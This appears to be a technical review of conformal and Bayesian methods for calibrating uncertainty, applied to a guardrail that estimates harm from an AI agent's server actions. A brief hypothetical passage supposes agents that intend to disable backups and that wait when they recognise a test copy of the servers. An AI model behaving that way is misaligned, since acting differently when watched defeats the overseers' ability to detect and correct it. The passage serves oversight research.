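A wrong model can also be too cautious. When Fong and Holmes predicted Boston house prices, a few prices were much further from the predictions than expected under a normal distribution. The Bayesian 80% intervals covered 86.0% of prices even with the reasonable prior. Conformal wrapping reduced coverage to 80.0% and the average interval width from 1.35 to 1.12.

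The effect was larger for yes-or-no outcomes. The task was to predict whether a breast tumour was malignant or benign from 30 measurements of its cell nuclei, using data from 569 tumours. The Bayesian set was the smallest set of labels with a posterior predictive probability of at least 80%. It contained the right label 99.0% of the time, because it always included the more likely label, which was nearly always correct.

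The wrapped sets had 81.2% coverage. They were empty for 18.6% of the tumours, because an accurate classifier can only get coverage down to 80% by returning some empty sets. When a wrapped set contained a label, that label was right 99.8% of the time. The Bayesian sets would have been better for an operator who wanted at least 80% coverage and did not mind more.

The empty sets were for tumours whose Bayesian probability was not close to 0 or 1. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting that probability instead.

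On 195 voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the Bayesian model returned both labels, indicating uncertainty, for 31.2% of the recordings. The wrapped version did so for only 0.3% and returned an empty set for another 7.0%. Among predictions with a single label, the error rate rose from 6.4% to 12.4%, although coverage still met the requested level at 81.5%. If the labels had been "harm" and "no harm", the wrapper would have turned many uncertain predictions into definite ones and nearly doubled the error rate among definite predictions.

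### Five groups with different noise

Fong and Holmes also simulated five groups of ten cases each. Their model allowed each group its own slope but assumed the same noise level in all of them, although the standard deviation of the noise actually ranged from 0.28 to 2.30. The target coverage was again 80%.

| Group | True noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Wrapped coverage | Wrapped width |
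|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 82.6% | 3.65 | 78.6% | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 52.2% | 3.61 | 81.2% | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 97.4% | 3.59 | 82.4% | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 3.57 | 83.6% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 82.6% | 3.61 | 79.6% | 3.47 |
| All | | 83.0% | 3.61 | 81.1% | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals missed almost half the outcomes in group 2, although their overall coverage, shown in the last row, was slightly above the target. The wrapper corrected this because Fong and Holmes calibrated each group separately. Calibrating on all 50 cases together would probably have narrowed the intervals a little, because overall coverage was already too high, and they would have missed even more outcomes in group 2.

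Separate calibration makes intervals wider than necessary when groups are small. In a second simulation, the noise was the same in every group, so the Bayesian model was correct. Its intervals had 79.8% coverage and an average width of 2.77. The wrapped intervals were 13% wider, mainly because ten cases give only a rough estimate of the threshold.

Groups in real data can be even smaller. Fong and Holmes applied the method to radon levels in 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. About half of the counties had four measurements or fewer. With four measurements, a finite interval can have at most 80% coverage. In one county with a single measurement, the method returned every possible value for a first-floor reading if the permitted error rate was below 50%, and no values otherwise.

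### Strong priors in the wrong place

Deliu and Liseo varied the prior more systematically. Each simulated dataset had 20 observations, and each observation was the number of successes in 20 trials with a 70% chance of success. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. With a neutral prior, the Bayesian intervals had good coverage and the conformal wrapper offered no clear advantage. With strong priors far from the truth, Bayesian coverage fell below 90%. Coverage of the wrapped intervals stayed above 90%, but the intervals became wider. They were narrowest when the prior was centred near 70%.

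An example with their set-up shows where the extra width comes from. Suppose the prior is centred on 30% and carries as much weight as the 400 observed trials. The posterior is then centred on 50%. The Bayesian interval runs from about 7 to 14 successes, but most outcomes lie between 11 and 17, so the interval contains only about half of the outcomes. A wrapper that scores outcomes by their distance from the prediction, as one of Deliu and Liseo's does, keeps the wrong centre. To include 17, its interval must also extend down to about 3, which makes it roughly twice as wide as necessary.

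*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) tries to limit this effect with heavy-tailed priors, which lose their influence when the data strongly contradict them. The size of the prediction sets then stays stable even if the prior is inaccurate.

### Averaging several models

A modeller who distrusts any single model can combine several, as Bhagwat and colleagues do in conformal Bayesian model averaging. Their first simulation used a quadratic curve and three candidate models, one of which was correct. With 60 training cases and a coverage target of 80%, the intervals from model averaging were 0.535 wide, compared with 0.534 for the correct model alone. The model without the squared term gave intervals 0.547 wide, and the model without the linear term gave intervals 0.577 wide. Coverage was about 80% in every case.

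In the second simulation, none of the 11 candidate models was correct. The outcomes followed part of an S-shaped curve, with noise that grew with the input, and the candidates approximated the curve with one to 11 terms. In the version with the steepest curve, the models covered between 83% and 86% of outcomes before wrapping and close to 80% after. The wrapped intervals were 3.99 wide for the one-term model and 2.92 for the two-term model. With three or more terms, the width stayed between 2.70 and 2.73, and averaging all 11 models gave a width of 2.68.

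Bhagwat and colleagues report only the average coverage over all inputs. The noise in this simulation has a standard deviation almost equal to the input. If the averaged intervals were correctly centred and equally wide everywhere, they would contain only about a third of the outcomes at an input of 3, and 5% of cases have larger inputs. The 80% coverage is therefore compatible with a failure as serious as the one in group 2.

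The experiment on Californian house prices used four models with two predictors each. With a sample of 150 districts, averaging gave the shortest intervals. Combining the four models' separate intervals by majority vote gave intervals about 15% longer.

### The Bayesian bootstrap has no such guarantee

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) describes a method that is not a conformal wrapper, despite its name. Gibson gives the training cases random weights, estimates how the fitted model's predictions would change under each set of weights, and uses the spread of those predictions as the forecast. A single parameter controls how uneven the weights are, and Gibson chooses the value that performs best on held-out data.

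The held-out data resemble calibration data, but the method does not rank the new case among them, so the counting argument behind conformal coverage does not apply. Gibson proves only that the average log-score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) approaches its value on new data as the held-out data grow. Gibson leaves finite-sample guarantees for future work.

On ten standard test functions with a 90% target, coverage averaged 86% and ranged from 70% to 97.5%. A Bayesian neural network also averaged 86%, with a range from 75% to 92.5%. Gibson's text gives the network's coverage as around 55%, which does not match these results. Each function had only about 20 test points, so the individual figures are rough. On Californian house prices, the 95% intervals covered 89.1% of outcomes. A simpler method, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network, covered 94.7%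 in about an eighth of the time.

Tuning a Bayesian model on its own training data can fail more severely. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) cites a 2021 proof by Hadji and Szabó about Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of an unknown curve. They proved that if the model's smoothness setting is chosen from the data, then for many true curves the probability that the Bayesian set contains the curve shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Enlarging the sets restores coverage under further assumptions.

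### Which errors are expensive

The tests by Fong and Holmes and by Bhagwat and colleagues all had an 80% coverage target, so their results can be compared. For each test, the last column of the table compares the flawed model's wrapped intervals with those of a better model or of the average of all models.

| Test | Flaw | Bayesian coverage | Extra width after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Errors assumed too small | 56.3% | None |
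| Boston houses | Errors assumed too small | 72.8% | 1% |
| Quadratic curve | Linear term missing | 80.4% | 8% |
| Diabetes | Measurements ignored | 77.9% | 40% |
| S-shaped curve | Only one term | 86.1% | 49% |

The model with the worst coverage was the easiest to repair, and the two flaws that were hardest to repair had left coverage near or above the target. A wrapper can rescale a model's uncertainty with almost no loss, but it cannot supply information that the predictions lack. The one-rate model in the running example has a flaw that is hard to repair.

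Requiring the set to be a single interval can also make it larger than necessary. A maintenance command might usually cause either no outage or one lasting several hours, and a single interval containing both would also include all the unlikely values in between. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (2026) allows the set to consist of separate pieces. In a simulation with clustered outcomes, this reduced the set's average size from 4.82 to 2.07 while still meeting the coverage requirement.

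Better data also narrow the intervals. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation*, Aditi and Becker (2026) simulated estimates of fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a quantum state matches the intended one. When they discarded up to half of the types of measurement, coverage stayed at roughly the 90% target, but the average interval width grew from about 0.14 to more than 0.25.

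### When the test cases change

In most of these experiments, the test cases came from the same source as the calibration cases, so by the theorem the wrapper was unlikely to fail. Aditi and Becker went beyond this setup in two of their tests.

In one experiment, the Bayesian model assumed that every state was a mixture of the intended state and one other known state. The researchers added up to 10% of a kind of noise that the model did not include. With no added noise, the Bayesian intervals had 90% coverage and were shorter than the conformal ones. As the noise increased, their coverage fell further below 90%, and they did not widen to compensate. The conformal intervals met the 90% target at every noise level.

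However, those conformal intervals came from a neural network, not from wrapping the Bayesian model. The network used 5,000 simulated states for training and another 5,000 for calibration, with anywhere from 0 to 100% of the added noise. Aditi and Becker anticipate the objection that the network had an unfair advantage. They reply that real noise is often impossible to model, and that calibrating on real data avoids the need to do so. For a guardrail, this reply is persuasive only if the records already contain the fault that the model omits.

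The other test measured coverage for states of different fidelity. Calibrating on all states together gave far too little coverage at some fidelities and too much at others. Using a separate threshold for each of ten fidelity ranges brought coverage close to 90% in most of them. Coverage within each range is not exactly guaranteed, because a new state's true range is unknown and the threshold has to be chosen using the network's estimate.

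Aditi and Becker then changed the type of noise in the test states without recalibrating. Both methods lost coverage for low-fidelity states, which are the furthest from the state the experimenter intended. The separate thresholds maintained coverage only when the intended state made up at least about half of the mixture.

With an 80% coverage target, the 133 test patients in each diabetes split should produce about 27 misses, which is plenty to count. If the event of interest had a probability of one in 10,000 per patient, there would be a 96% chance that none of the 442 patients had it, and the study would give almost no information about the wrapper's performance.

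The researchers also chose each flaw and knew the true outcome of every test case. Those outcomes did not depend on the predictions, since a tumour is malignant or benign whatever a model predicts. But if a guardrail blocks a deletion, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

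## Experiments with approximate and amortized posteriors

Posterior sampling like that of Fong and Holmes can be too slow for a guardrail that checks thousands of commands a day. The guardrail may have to use amortized inference instead, in which a trained network supplies an approximate posterior. Whether the conformal guarantee holds despite the network's errors depends on when the company finalizes the approximation and on whether the new case is scored in the same way as the old ones.

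### Approximations fixed before calibration

Split conformal prediction stays valid for any score fixed before calibration, including one computed from an approximate posterior. The method in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) relies on this. It draws its posterior samples using only the training data, so the calibration cases don't influence how they are scored. The method would be valid with four samples or 4,000, though four would give cruder scores.

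A bad approximation can raise the calibrated limit, but the limit still holds for 95% of actions. Suppose outage durations vary around the exact posterior's forecast with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so that the 95% limit is about 8 minutes above the forecast. If a network gets the forecasts right but reports a standard deviation of 1 minute, calibration adds back the missing margin and the limit is unchanged. If the network's forecasts contain a random error with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the calibrated limit is about 21 minutes above the forecast.

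### How full conformal Bayes loses its symmetry

In full conformal prediction, the new case must influence the scores in the same way as the old ones. Suppose two past outages and a new one are independent draws from a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown centre, and the prior on the centre is flat. The procedure drops a candidate value for the new outage if it is further from the model's centre than both past outages are. When the model's centre is the average of all three, each outage is equally likely to be the furthest away, so coverage is two thirds.

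| How the model gets its centre | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Average of all three outages | 67% |
| Average of the two past outages | 33% |
| One posterior sample based on the two past outages | 53% |
| First outage that a network reads | 50% |
| First outage that a network reads after shuffling all three | 67% |

The second row is an example of tuning on part of the data. The two past outages are equally far from their average, so the set contains the new outage only if it falls between them, which happens a third of the time.

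An approximate posterior that is much too narrow has nearly the same effect. Its samples all lie close to the average of the past outages, so reweighting them for the candidate changes almost nothing, however many there are. In *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation*, Savitsky and Gershunskaya (2024) describe how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a fast approximation for its monthly employment estimates because standard sampling can take too long. The approximation treats the model's parameters as independent in the posterior. If two parameters had a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals from such an approximation would contain only 61% of the exact posterior probability. Savitsky and Gershunskaya note that conformal Bayes requires valid posterior samples, which they do not have.

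In the third row, the model uses Fong and Holmes's reweighting with a single sample. A single sample always has a weight of 1, so the candidate has no influence and the model is still biased towards the past outages. With more samples, coverage rises back towards 67%. Randomness alone does not reduce coverage, since one sample from the posterior given all three outages would also give 67%. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) proves more generally that random scores keep the guarantee if their random parts are conditionally independent and their distribution does not depend on the order of the cases.

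Reweighting can also fail completely. Deliu and Liseo give the example of a Gaussian process without noise, which passes exactly through every data point, including the candidate. Scoring each case with a model fitted to all the others can avoid this, but it requires n + 1 sets of weights per candidate instead of one.

The last two rows concern networks that read the cases as a sequence. If the network centres its prediction on the first outage, the set contains the new outage only when the new outage is closer to the first than the second outage is. If the network centred its prediction on the last outage, which is the candidate, the set would include every candidate and be useless. *TabMGP* (2025) notes that large language models and other general transformers are sensitive to order in this way, unlike TabPFN, a transformer trained to approximate Bayesian predictions for tables of data.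 *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that a later version, TabPFNv2, attaches a signature to each row, but that users can disable the signature without losing accuracy. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) proves the usual coverage guarantee for transformers that ignore order.

Shuffling all the cases, including the candidate, restores the symmetry for other networks. But the order of events in an incident log may be useful to a world model, and shuffling would discard it. If the order matters, the cases may also not be exchangeable.

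### Posteriors over hidden parameters

Scientists use simulation-based inference to estimate a hidden parameter θ when they have a simulator that turns θ into data x but no usable formula for the probability of x given θ. They run the simulator many times and train a network on the resulting pairs of θ and x to output an approximate posterior, q(θ | x).

These networks are often overconfident. Delaunoy (2024) argues in the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* that overconfidence harms science more than excessive caution does, because underestimating uncertainty can lead scientists to reject a correct hypothesis, while overestimating it can only keep them from rejecting a wrong one. Overconfidence is also the worse error for a guardrail, which may approve a dangerous action if the network wrongly rules out the hypothesis that predicts harm. Delaunoy proposes a training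 penalty that favours caution, called balancing, and Bayesian neural networks for cases where simulations require a lot of computation. In his tests, the balanced networks were often either close to calibrated or underconfident, but this is an experimental finding without a guarantee.

Conformal calibration can guarantee coverage because the simulator provides labeled examples. One draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get x, and checks whether the network's region for x contains that θ.

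### CANVI

Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, turned this idea into a procedure called CANVI:

1. Train several networks, for example with different training objectives.
2. Draw N calibration pairs from the prior and the simulator. For each network, compute the score 1/q(θ | x) for every pair and set the usual conformal threshold.
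3. For each network, define the region for an observation x as all values of θ with a score no higher than the threshold. Estimate the region's average volume on further simulated observations.
4. Choose the network with the smallest average volume.
5. Draw N new pairs and compute a new threshold for the chosen network.

The fifth step is necessary because the choice in the fourth depends on the calibration pairs. Suppose 20 networks are equally good and each has its own 99 pairs. The network that gets the lowest threshold by chance has the smallest region, and that region would typically have about 90% coverage instead of 95%. Patel and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness conditions and with accurate volume estimates, the chosen network is very likely to be close to the best one. More simulated pairs tighten this result.

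On standard benchmark tasks, CANVI's coverage almost exactly matched every requested level, while the coverage of six other methods was inconsistent. Calibration took less than a second per task and used 10% of the simulations.

Two further tests compared three training objectives. ELBO and its refinement IWBO tend to make a network concentrate on one peak of the posterior, whereas FAVI encourages it to cover every plausible value. The first test used a simulated time series with two hidden parameters. In the second, a simulator used 11 hidden parameters to produce galaxy spectra, which show the amount of light at each wavelength. The target coverage was 95%.

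| Test | Objective | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average volume after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | ELBO | 4.0% | 95.0% | 1.32 |
| Time series | IWBO | 40.7% | 95.5% | 1.42 |
| Time series | FAVI | 92.6% | 94.9% | 0.75 |
| Galaxies | ELBO | 68.2% | 95.0% | Infinite |
| Galaxies | IWBO | 92.5% | 95.1% | 1.4 billion |
| Galaxies | FAVI | 95.3% | 94.6% | 5.4 million |

Calibration corrected the coverage of even the network that started at 4%, but the resulting region was nearly twice as large as the best network's. For the galaxies, the ELBO network had given some true parameters so little probability that the computer rounded it to zero, so the calibrated region had to include every possible parameter value. The IWBO network looked almost calibrated beforehand, yet its region had roughly 260 times the volume of FAVI's. That is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in each of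 the 11 dimensions, and both volume estimates are very uncertain.

The volumes are hard to estimate for the same reason that the regions are large. When Patel and colleagues sampled only from the narrow ELBO posterior in the time-series test, they got a volume of 50.7 instead of 1.32, because a few rare samples had enormous weights. Mixing in samples from the prior brought the estimate down to 1.42.

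### One threshold or many

Even with an exact posterior, CANVI's regions can have the wrong coverage for some observations, although Patel and colleagues write that the coverage would be right for every observation. Suppose the exact posterior is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of all observations and 3 for the other half. A single density threshold with 90% coverage overall gives 96% coverage in the first group and 84% in the second.

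In *CP4SBI*, Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) therefore let the threshold depend on the observation and test two ways of doing so. The first, LoCart, uses a regression tree to sort observations into groups with similar scores and gives each group its own threshold. The guarantee then holds on average within each group. The second, CDF, replaces a score with its rank among the scores of samples from the network's posterior for that observation. In the example with two standard deviations, this would give 90% coverage in both groups. With an inexact network, CDF still guarantees overall coverage, and coverage for individual observations improves as the network does.

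The researchers used ten benchmark tasks with samples available from the true posterior, which let them measure coverage for individual observations. Each task had 10,000 simulations, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for calibration. With one common type of network, both methods came significantly closer than the alternatives to the 90% target for individual observations on eight of the ten tasks. A single threshold worked better on a predator-prey model. With a diffusion model, which produces samples but no formula for the posterior, LoCart was among the best methods on seven tasks. With only 2,000 simulations in total, LoCart did about as well as a single threshold, probably because its groups contained too few cases.

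Strictly, LoCart needs separate data to build the tree and to set the thresholds. Cabezas and colleagues used all the calibration data for both, which is a mild form of the tuning that CANVI's fifth step corrects. They report that this reuse had little effect on average coverage.

Another experiment applied LoCart to a model of electrical activity in a small column of brain tissue. LoCart gave regions of different sizes for different pairs of parameters, while a single threshold always gave large regions and the uncalibrated network always gave small ones. There is no true posterior for comparison, so the result shows that LoCart adapts but not whether it does so correctly.

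### When the simulator is wrong

All of these guarantees average over parameters from the prior and data from the simulator, so calibration on simulated data cannot detect an error in either one. Suppose a sensor measures the temperature of a disk with a random error of 1 degree, the simulator reproduces that error, and the prior is very wide. The 95% interval is then the reading plus or minus about 2 degrees. If the real sensor also reads 2 degrees too high, the interval contains the true temperature only 48% of the time, but coverage measured on a million simulated calibration pairs would still be about 95%. Patel and colleagues leave the problem of wrong simulators to future work. Savitsky and Gershunskaya propose a correction for employment statistics that simulates new datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and measures how far the intervals miss, so it also works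 only if the model is correct.

A few real measurements with known parameters can reveal the problem. In the sensor example, four such measurements would have an average error of about 2 degrees with a standard error of half a degree, which is strong evidence of an offset.

RoPE, which Antoine Wehenkel and colleagues published in 2025, uses measurements of this kind to correct the network. According to *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), RoPE runs the simulator with each known parameter and adjusts the network until it represents the real and simulated data similarly. It then matches a batch of new real measurements to fresh simulations and combines the posteriors of the matched simulations.

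*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that RoPE requires a full batch of new measurements at once, but a guardrail usually has to judge one action at a time. When *MA-SBI* (2026) tested RoPE with only three new observations, the full algorithm failed because it could match an observation to simulations with the wrong parameters. Labels did not guarantee success for other methods either. A network trained with the true parameters of 500 calibration cases memorized those cases and had an error score of about 0.95 on one benchmark. The score is how accurately a classifier can tell the network's posterior samples from correct ones, so 0.5 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible.

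O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, consider the availability of labelled measurements a strong assumption that often fails in practice. Their method needs only unlabelled real observations. It adds an error term to the simulator's output and fits the size of that term so that the simulated data resemble the real data.

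For the sensor, if the prior has the right average temperature, their simplest error model would add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The 95% interval would become 2.2 times as wide and contain the truth about 99% of the time. But the readings would be the same if the sensor were accurate and the disks were 2 degrees hotter than the prior assumed. O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that a method can fit observed data better by changing what the hidden parameter means. They assume that the real world distorts the simulator's output without changing that meaning, and do not guarantee coverage.

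With at least 19 labelled real measurements, conformal calibration can give a finite 95% interval without assuming the simulator is accurate. The interval may be wide with so few cases, so *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) supplements a small real calibration set with many simulated cases. A later version, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reviews, lets the user cap the coverage lost to bad simulations. With a cap of two percentage points, a 95% set keeps at least 93% coverage however poor the simulations are, though the method still requires real labels.

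### Claims whose truth nobody observes

A scientist AI would answer many questions for which no such labels exist. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of intentions, thoughts and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly and whose probability one can only infer. A company can count how often its server agent asks for permission to change the backup settings, but it can't look up whether the agent intended to disable the backups.

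Calibration without labels is possible if one knows exactly how the hidden quantity produces the data. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) calibrates reconstructions of unseen images using only blurred or noisy measurements of them. It uses Charles Stein's formula, which estimates a reconstruction's average squared error from the measurements and the noise level. Coverage should be close to the requested level when each image has many pixels. *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) extends the method to maps of mass in the universe, again for a known type of noise. If one applied Stein's formula to many of the disk sensors, with the readings themselves as estimates, it would give an average squared error of 1 instead of the true 5, because it assumes that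 the sensors have no offset.

Nobody has a comparable formula for how intentions produce behaviour. Suppose 10% of agents ask for permission to change the backup settings, and two models both predict this rate. In the first model, only agents that intend to disable the backups ask. In the second, only 1% of agents have that intention, and all of them ask, but so do about 9% of the others, for innocent reasons. Both models are perfectly calibrated for requests, but when an agent asks, the first gives a 100% probability of bad intent and the second gives 10%.

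Further outcomes may distinguish the models. If the company grants 100 requests on a copy of its servers and the agents act on their intentions, the first model predicts 100 disabled backups and the second about 10. Observable outcomes can therefore refute a model's account of hidden facts when rival accounts predict different outcomes. They can also support an upper limit on a hidden rate, given an assumption about behaviour. If agents with bad intent act on it at least half the time, and 3% of the agents disable the backups, then at most 6% had that intent. But the assumption is also a claim about hidden facts, and it would fail if some agents recognized that the servers were a copy and waited.

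Developers could also calibrate on claims that people can check. A scientist AI's data would include direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements, so its developers could compare its probabilities with known answers. The guarantee would transfer to claims about intentions only if the two kinds of claim were exchangeable, and there is little reason to expect that, since a network may judge proofs very well but motives poorly.

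Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that the network might get little training in answering factual questions outside science and mathematics. Their design makes the network estimate whether a claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made the claim, so it gets this training in every area the data cover. They also expect the estimates to be accurate because true facts tend to explain many different records. They call these ideas premises that developers should test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased. Such tests can find contradictions, but they could miss a network that gives the same wrong answer of 10% to every version of the question about backups.

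### Margins and abstention

In place of calibration labels, Bengio and colleagues propose conservative margins and abstention. Write Q for the network's probability and P for the exact posterior probability of the same statement. If the two differ by at most δ, then

Q < b − δ implies P < b.

With a harm limit of 1% and a δ of 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail would approve an action only if the network's estimate was below 0.8%. If δ were 1 point or more, the guardrail would have to block every action. If the difference stays within δ for most queries but not all, the implication holds with the corresponding probability.

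This works for hidden claims too, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. Whether the posterior probability of bad intent is below 1% has a definite answer, even if nobody will ever know the agent's intent. Labels for the network's approximation error therefore exist in principle. Developers could compute the posterior slowly and accurately for 999 queries, rank the differences from the network's answers from smallest to largest, and use the 990th as δ. If new queries are exchangeable with these, the margin would be large enough 99% of the time. Javanmardi and colleagues studied this kind of calibration on whole distributions. Here the labels would take a lot of computation but could be obtained. Computing them may still be infeasible for the hardest queries, and the easier ones may not be exchangeable with them. Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the approximation error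 to future work.

Like CANVI's thresholds, such a margin would correct only the network's error in approximating the posterior. The one-rate model's estimate of 0.6% for an unusual action would still meet the stricter limit of 0.8%.

Bengio and colleagues prefer the system to abstain when the approximation error may be large, meaning that it gives no prediction and a safe fallback takes over. If a question is ambiguous, they want the dangerous interpretation to count towards the estimated harm. These rules are sensible, but a system that abstained on every claim nobody can check would not answer questions about intentions at all, and the company would have to decide those cases another way.

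Abstention also fails when the network is confidently wrong. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address this with a property they call epistemic caution. At a level of 2%, a failure is a query for which the network gives a probability below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%, or a probability above 99% when the posterior probability is below 98%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training if the network's answers converge to the posterior for the queries it receives in use. They acknowledge that, after any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

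## Trials and logged decisions: predicting harm from actions not taken

Records of similar commands that did run can be used to estimate what a blocked command would have done, because a command's outcome, unlike an agent's intentions, is easy to observe once the command runs. But whoever decided which commands to run did not choose at random, so the records are a biased sample.

### Potential outcomes and propensities

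For each proposed command, let Y(1) be what happens if it runs and Y(0) what happens if it does not. These are its potential outcomes, and the log can contain only one of them. Let X be the recorded description of the command and its situation, and let T be 1 if the command ran. The propensity,

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x),

is the chance that the logged policy, meaning the people or software behind the past decisions, ran a command with description x.

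In the running example, suppose human operators ran every routine action that the agent proposed but only a tenth of the unusual ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, the log would contain 99,000 routine actions with 99 harms and 100 unusual actions with 50 harms. The harm rate in the log would be 0.15%, but running every proposed action would cause harm in 0.599% of cases. With a target of 0.2%, risk control based on the one-rate model would approve every action.

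Counting each logged case 1/e(x) times removes the bias. Each of the 50 unusual harms then counts ten times, which brings the total back to 599 harms per 100,000 proposals.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) applies the same correction to prediction intervals. It uses weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019 to handle changes in the mix of situations.

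By Bayes' rule, the share of executed commands with description x is proportional to p(x) × e(x), where p(x) is the share among all proposals. Going from executed commands to all proposals therefore means multiplying by 1/e(x). In ordinary conformal prediction, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Here, case i is the new one with probability

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ₊₁), where wᵢ = 1/e(xᵢ).

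The threshold is the lowest score such that executed cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new case's weight, but the new case's score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The resulting interval contains Y(1) with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over all proposals, including those the old policy would have blocked.

Suppose the company has executed 99 actions, each with a propensity of 50% and therefore a weight of 2. It wants a 95% limit on the outage from a new action.

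| Propensity of the new action | Its weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 95th smallest score |
| 20% | 5 | 97th smallest score |
| 10% | 10 | Highest score |
| 5% | 20 | Infinite |

The limit becomes infinite once the propensity falls below about 9.6%, because the new action's weight then exceeds 5% of the total. More data lowers this threshold. With a propensity of 1%, a finite 95% limit requires 950 executed actions of the same kind as the 99, and a limit with an error rate of one in 10,000 requires about half a million. With a propensity of zero, the limit is infinite however much data there is, though Lei and Candès point out that coverage still holds because an infinite interval contains every outcome.

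A guardrail that always blocks certain actions gives them a propensity of zero, so no one can tell from its log whether it was right to block them. The company could let a random fraction through, but in the running example, letting through a tenth of the unusual actions caused 50 harms.

### What a randomized trial secures

The method needs two main assumptions. Overlap means that every kind of action had some chance of running. No hidden confounding means that, among cases with the same recorded description, the decision to run the action was unrelated to its potential outcomes. A trial that decides by coin flip whether to run each proposed action satisfies both assumptions and makes the propensity known exactly. The coverage guarantee then holds for any sample size, however bad the world model is.

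Predicting harm from a randomized trial also requires conditions that randomization does not guarantee. Participants must comply with their assignments, so aborting a command halfway is a violation. One case's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which fails if deleting files on one server breaks a second server. New proposals must resemble those in the trial, apart from differences that the weights can correct.

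Without a trial, the company usually has to estimate the propensities. Lei and Candès prove that coverage then drops by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, when the weights are scaled to average one. If operators ran 10% of unusual actions and the company believed they ran 20%, coverage in the running example would drop by at most 0.5 percentage points. That hardly matters for a 90% limit but could invalidate a limit that should be exceeded only once in 10,000 times. With enough data, coverage is approximately right if either the propensities or the model's predicted quantiles are accurate.

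Lei and Candès compared the method with BART, a flexible Bayesian model that adds up many small decision trees. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases in each of eight settings, with propensities between 25% and 50%. When the noise was the same for every case, BART's 95% intervals had the right coverage, and wrapping widened them only slightly. When the noise varied, BART's intervals covered too few outcomes, especially if the features were correlated, while the wrapped intervals had almost exactly 95% coverage. BART did worst on the noisiest cases, where wrapping improved its coverage but did not match the results of wrapping models that predict quantiles directly.

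### Hidden confounding as a credal set

Suppose that before approving a deletion, the operators phone a colleague to ask whether anyone has checked the backups, and nobody records the answer. The backups have been checked for half of all proposed deletions. Those deletions cause harm 1% of the time when run, compared with 20% for the rest. The operators run 90% of the deletions with checked backups and 10% of the others.

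Among the deletions that ran, the harm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If an agent ran every deletion, the rate would be 10.5%. Weighting cannot correct this difference, because the recorded descriptions are all alike and each has a propensity of 50%. No statistic computed from the log would reveal the problem either.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) and *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) extend conformal prediction to hidden confounding of limited strength. Both build on a model Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, in which knowing the hidden cause would multiply or divide the odds that the action ran by at most a number Γ. In the example, the odds are 1 to 1 without the colleague's answer and 9 to 1 or 1 to 9 with it, so Γ must be at least 9.

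Under this assumption, each case's weight is unknown but lies in a known range. For a propensity of 50%, the range is from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. The cautious threshold is calculated with the highest possible weight on every score above it and the lowest on every other score. With 99 past actions and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score if Γ is 1, the 98th if Γ is 2 and the highest if Γ is 5. If Γ is above about 5.2, the threshold is infinite. For the Γ of 9 in the example, a finite threshold requires at least 171 past actions.

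Each allowed set of weights gives a different distribution of outcomes, and all of these distributions are consistent with the log. Together they form a credal set. Harm could be up to nine times as common among the blocked deletions as among those that ran, which puts the rate among blocked deletions at up to 26.1%. Averaging over both halves gives an upper probability of harm of 14.5%. The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower probability of 1.6%, and the true rate of 10.5% lies between the two.

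If the company had assumed a Γ of 2, the upper probability would have been 4.4%, less than half the true rate. The company has to choose Γ by judgement because it depends on something the log doesn't record. It could measure how strongly the recorded causes affect the odds and assume that no hidden cause is stronger, but the operators' phone call might have affected them more than anything in the log.

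### Causes that the guardrail cannot see

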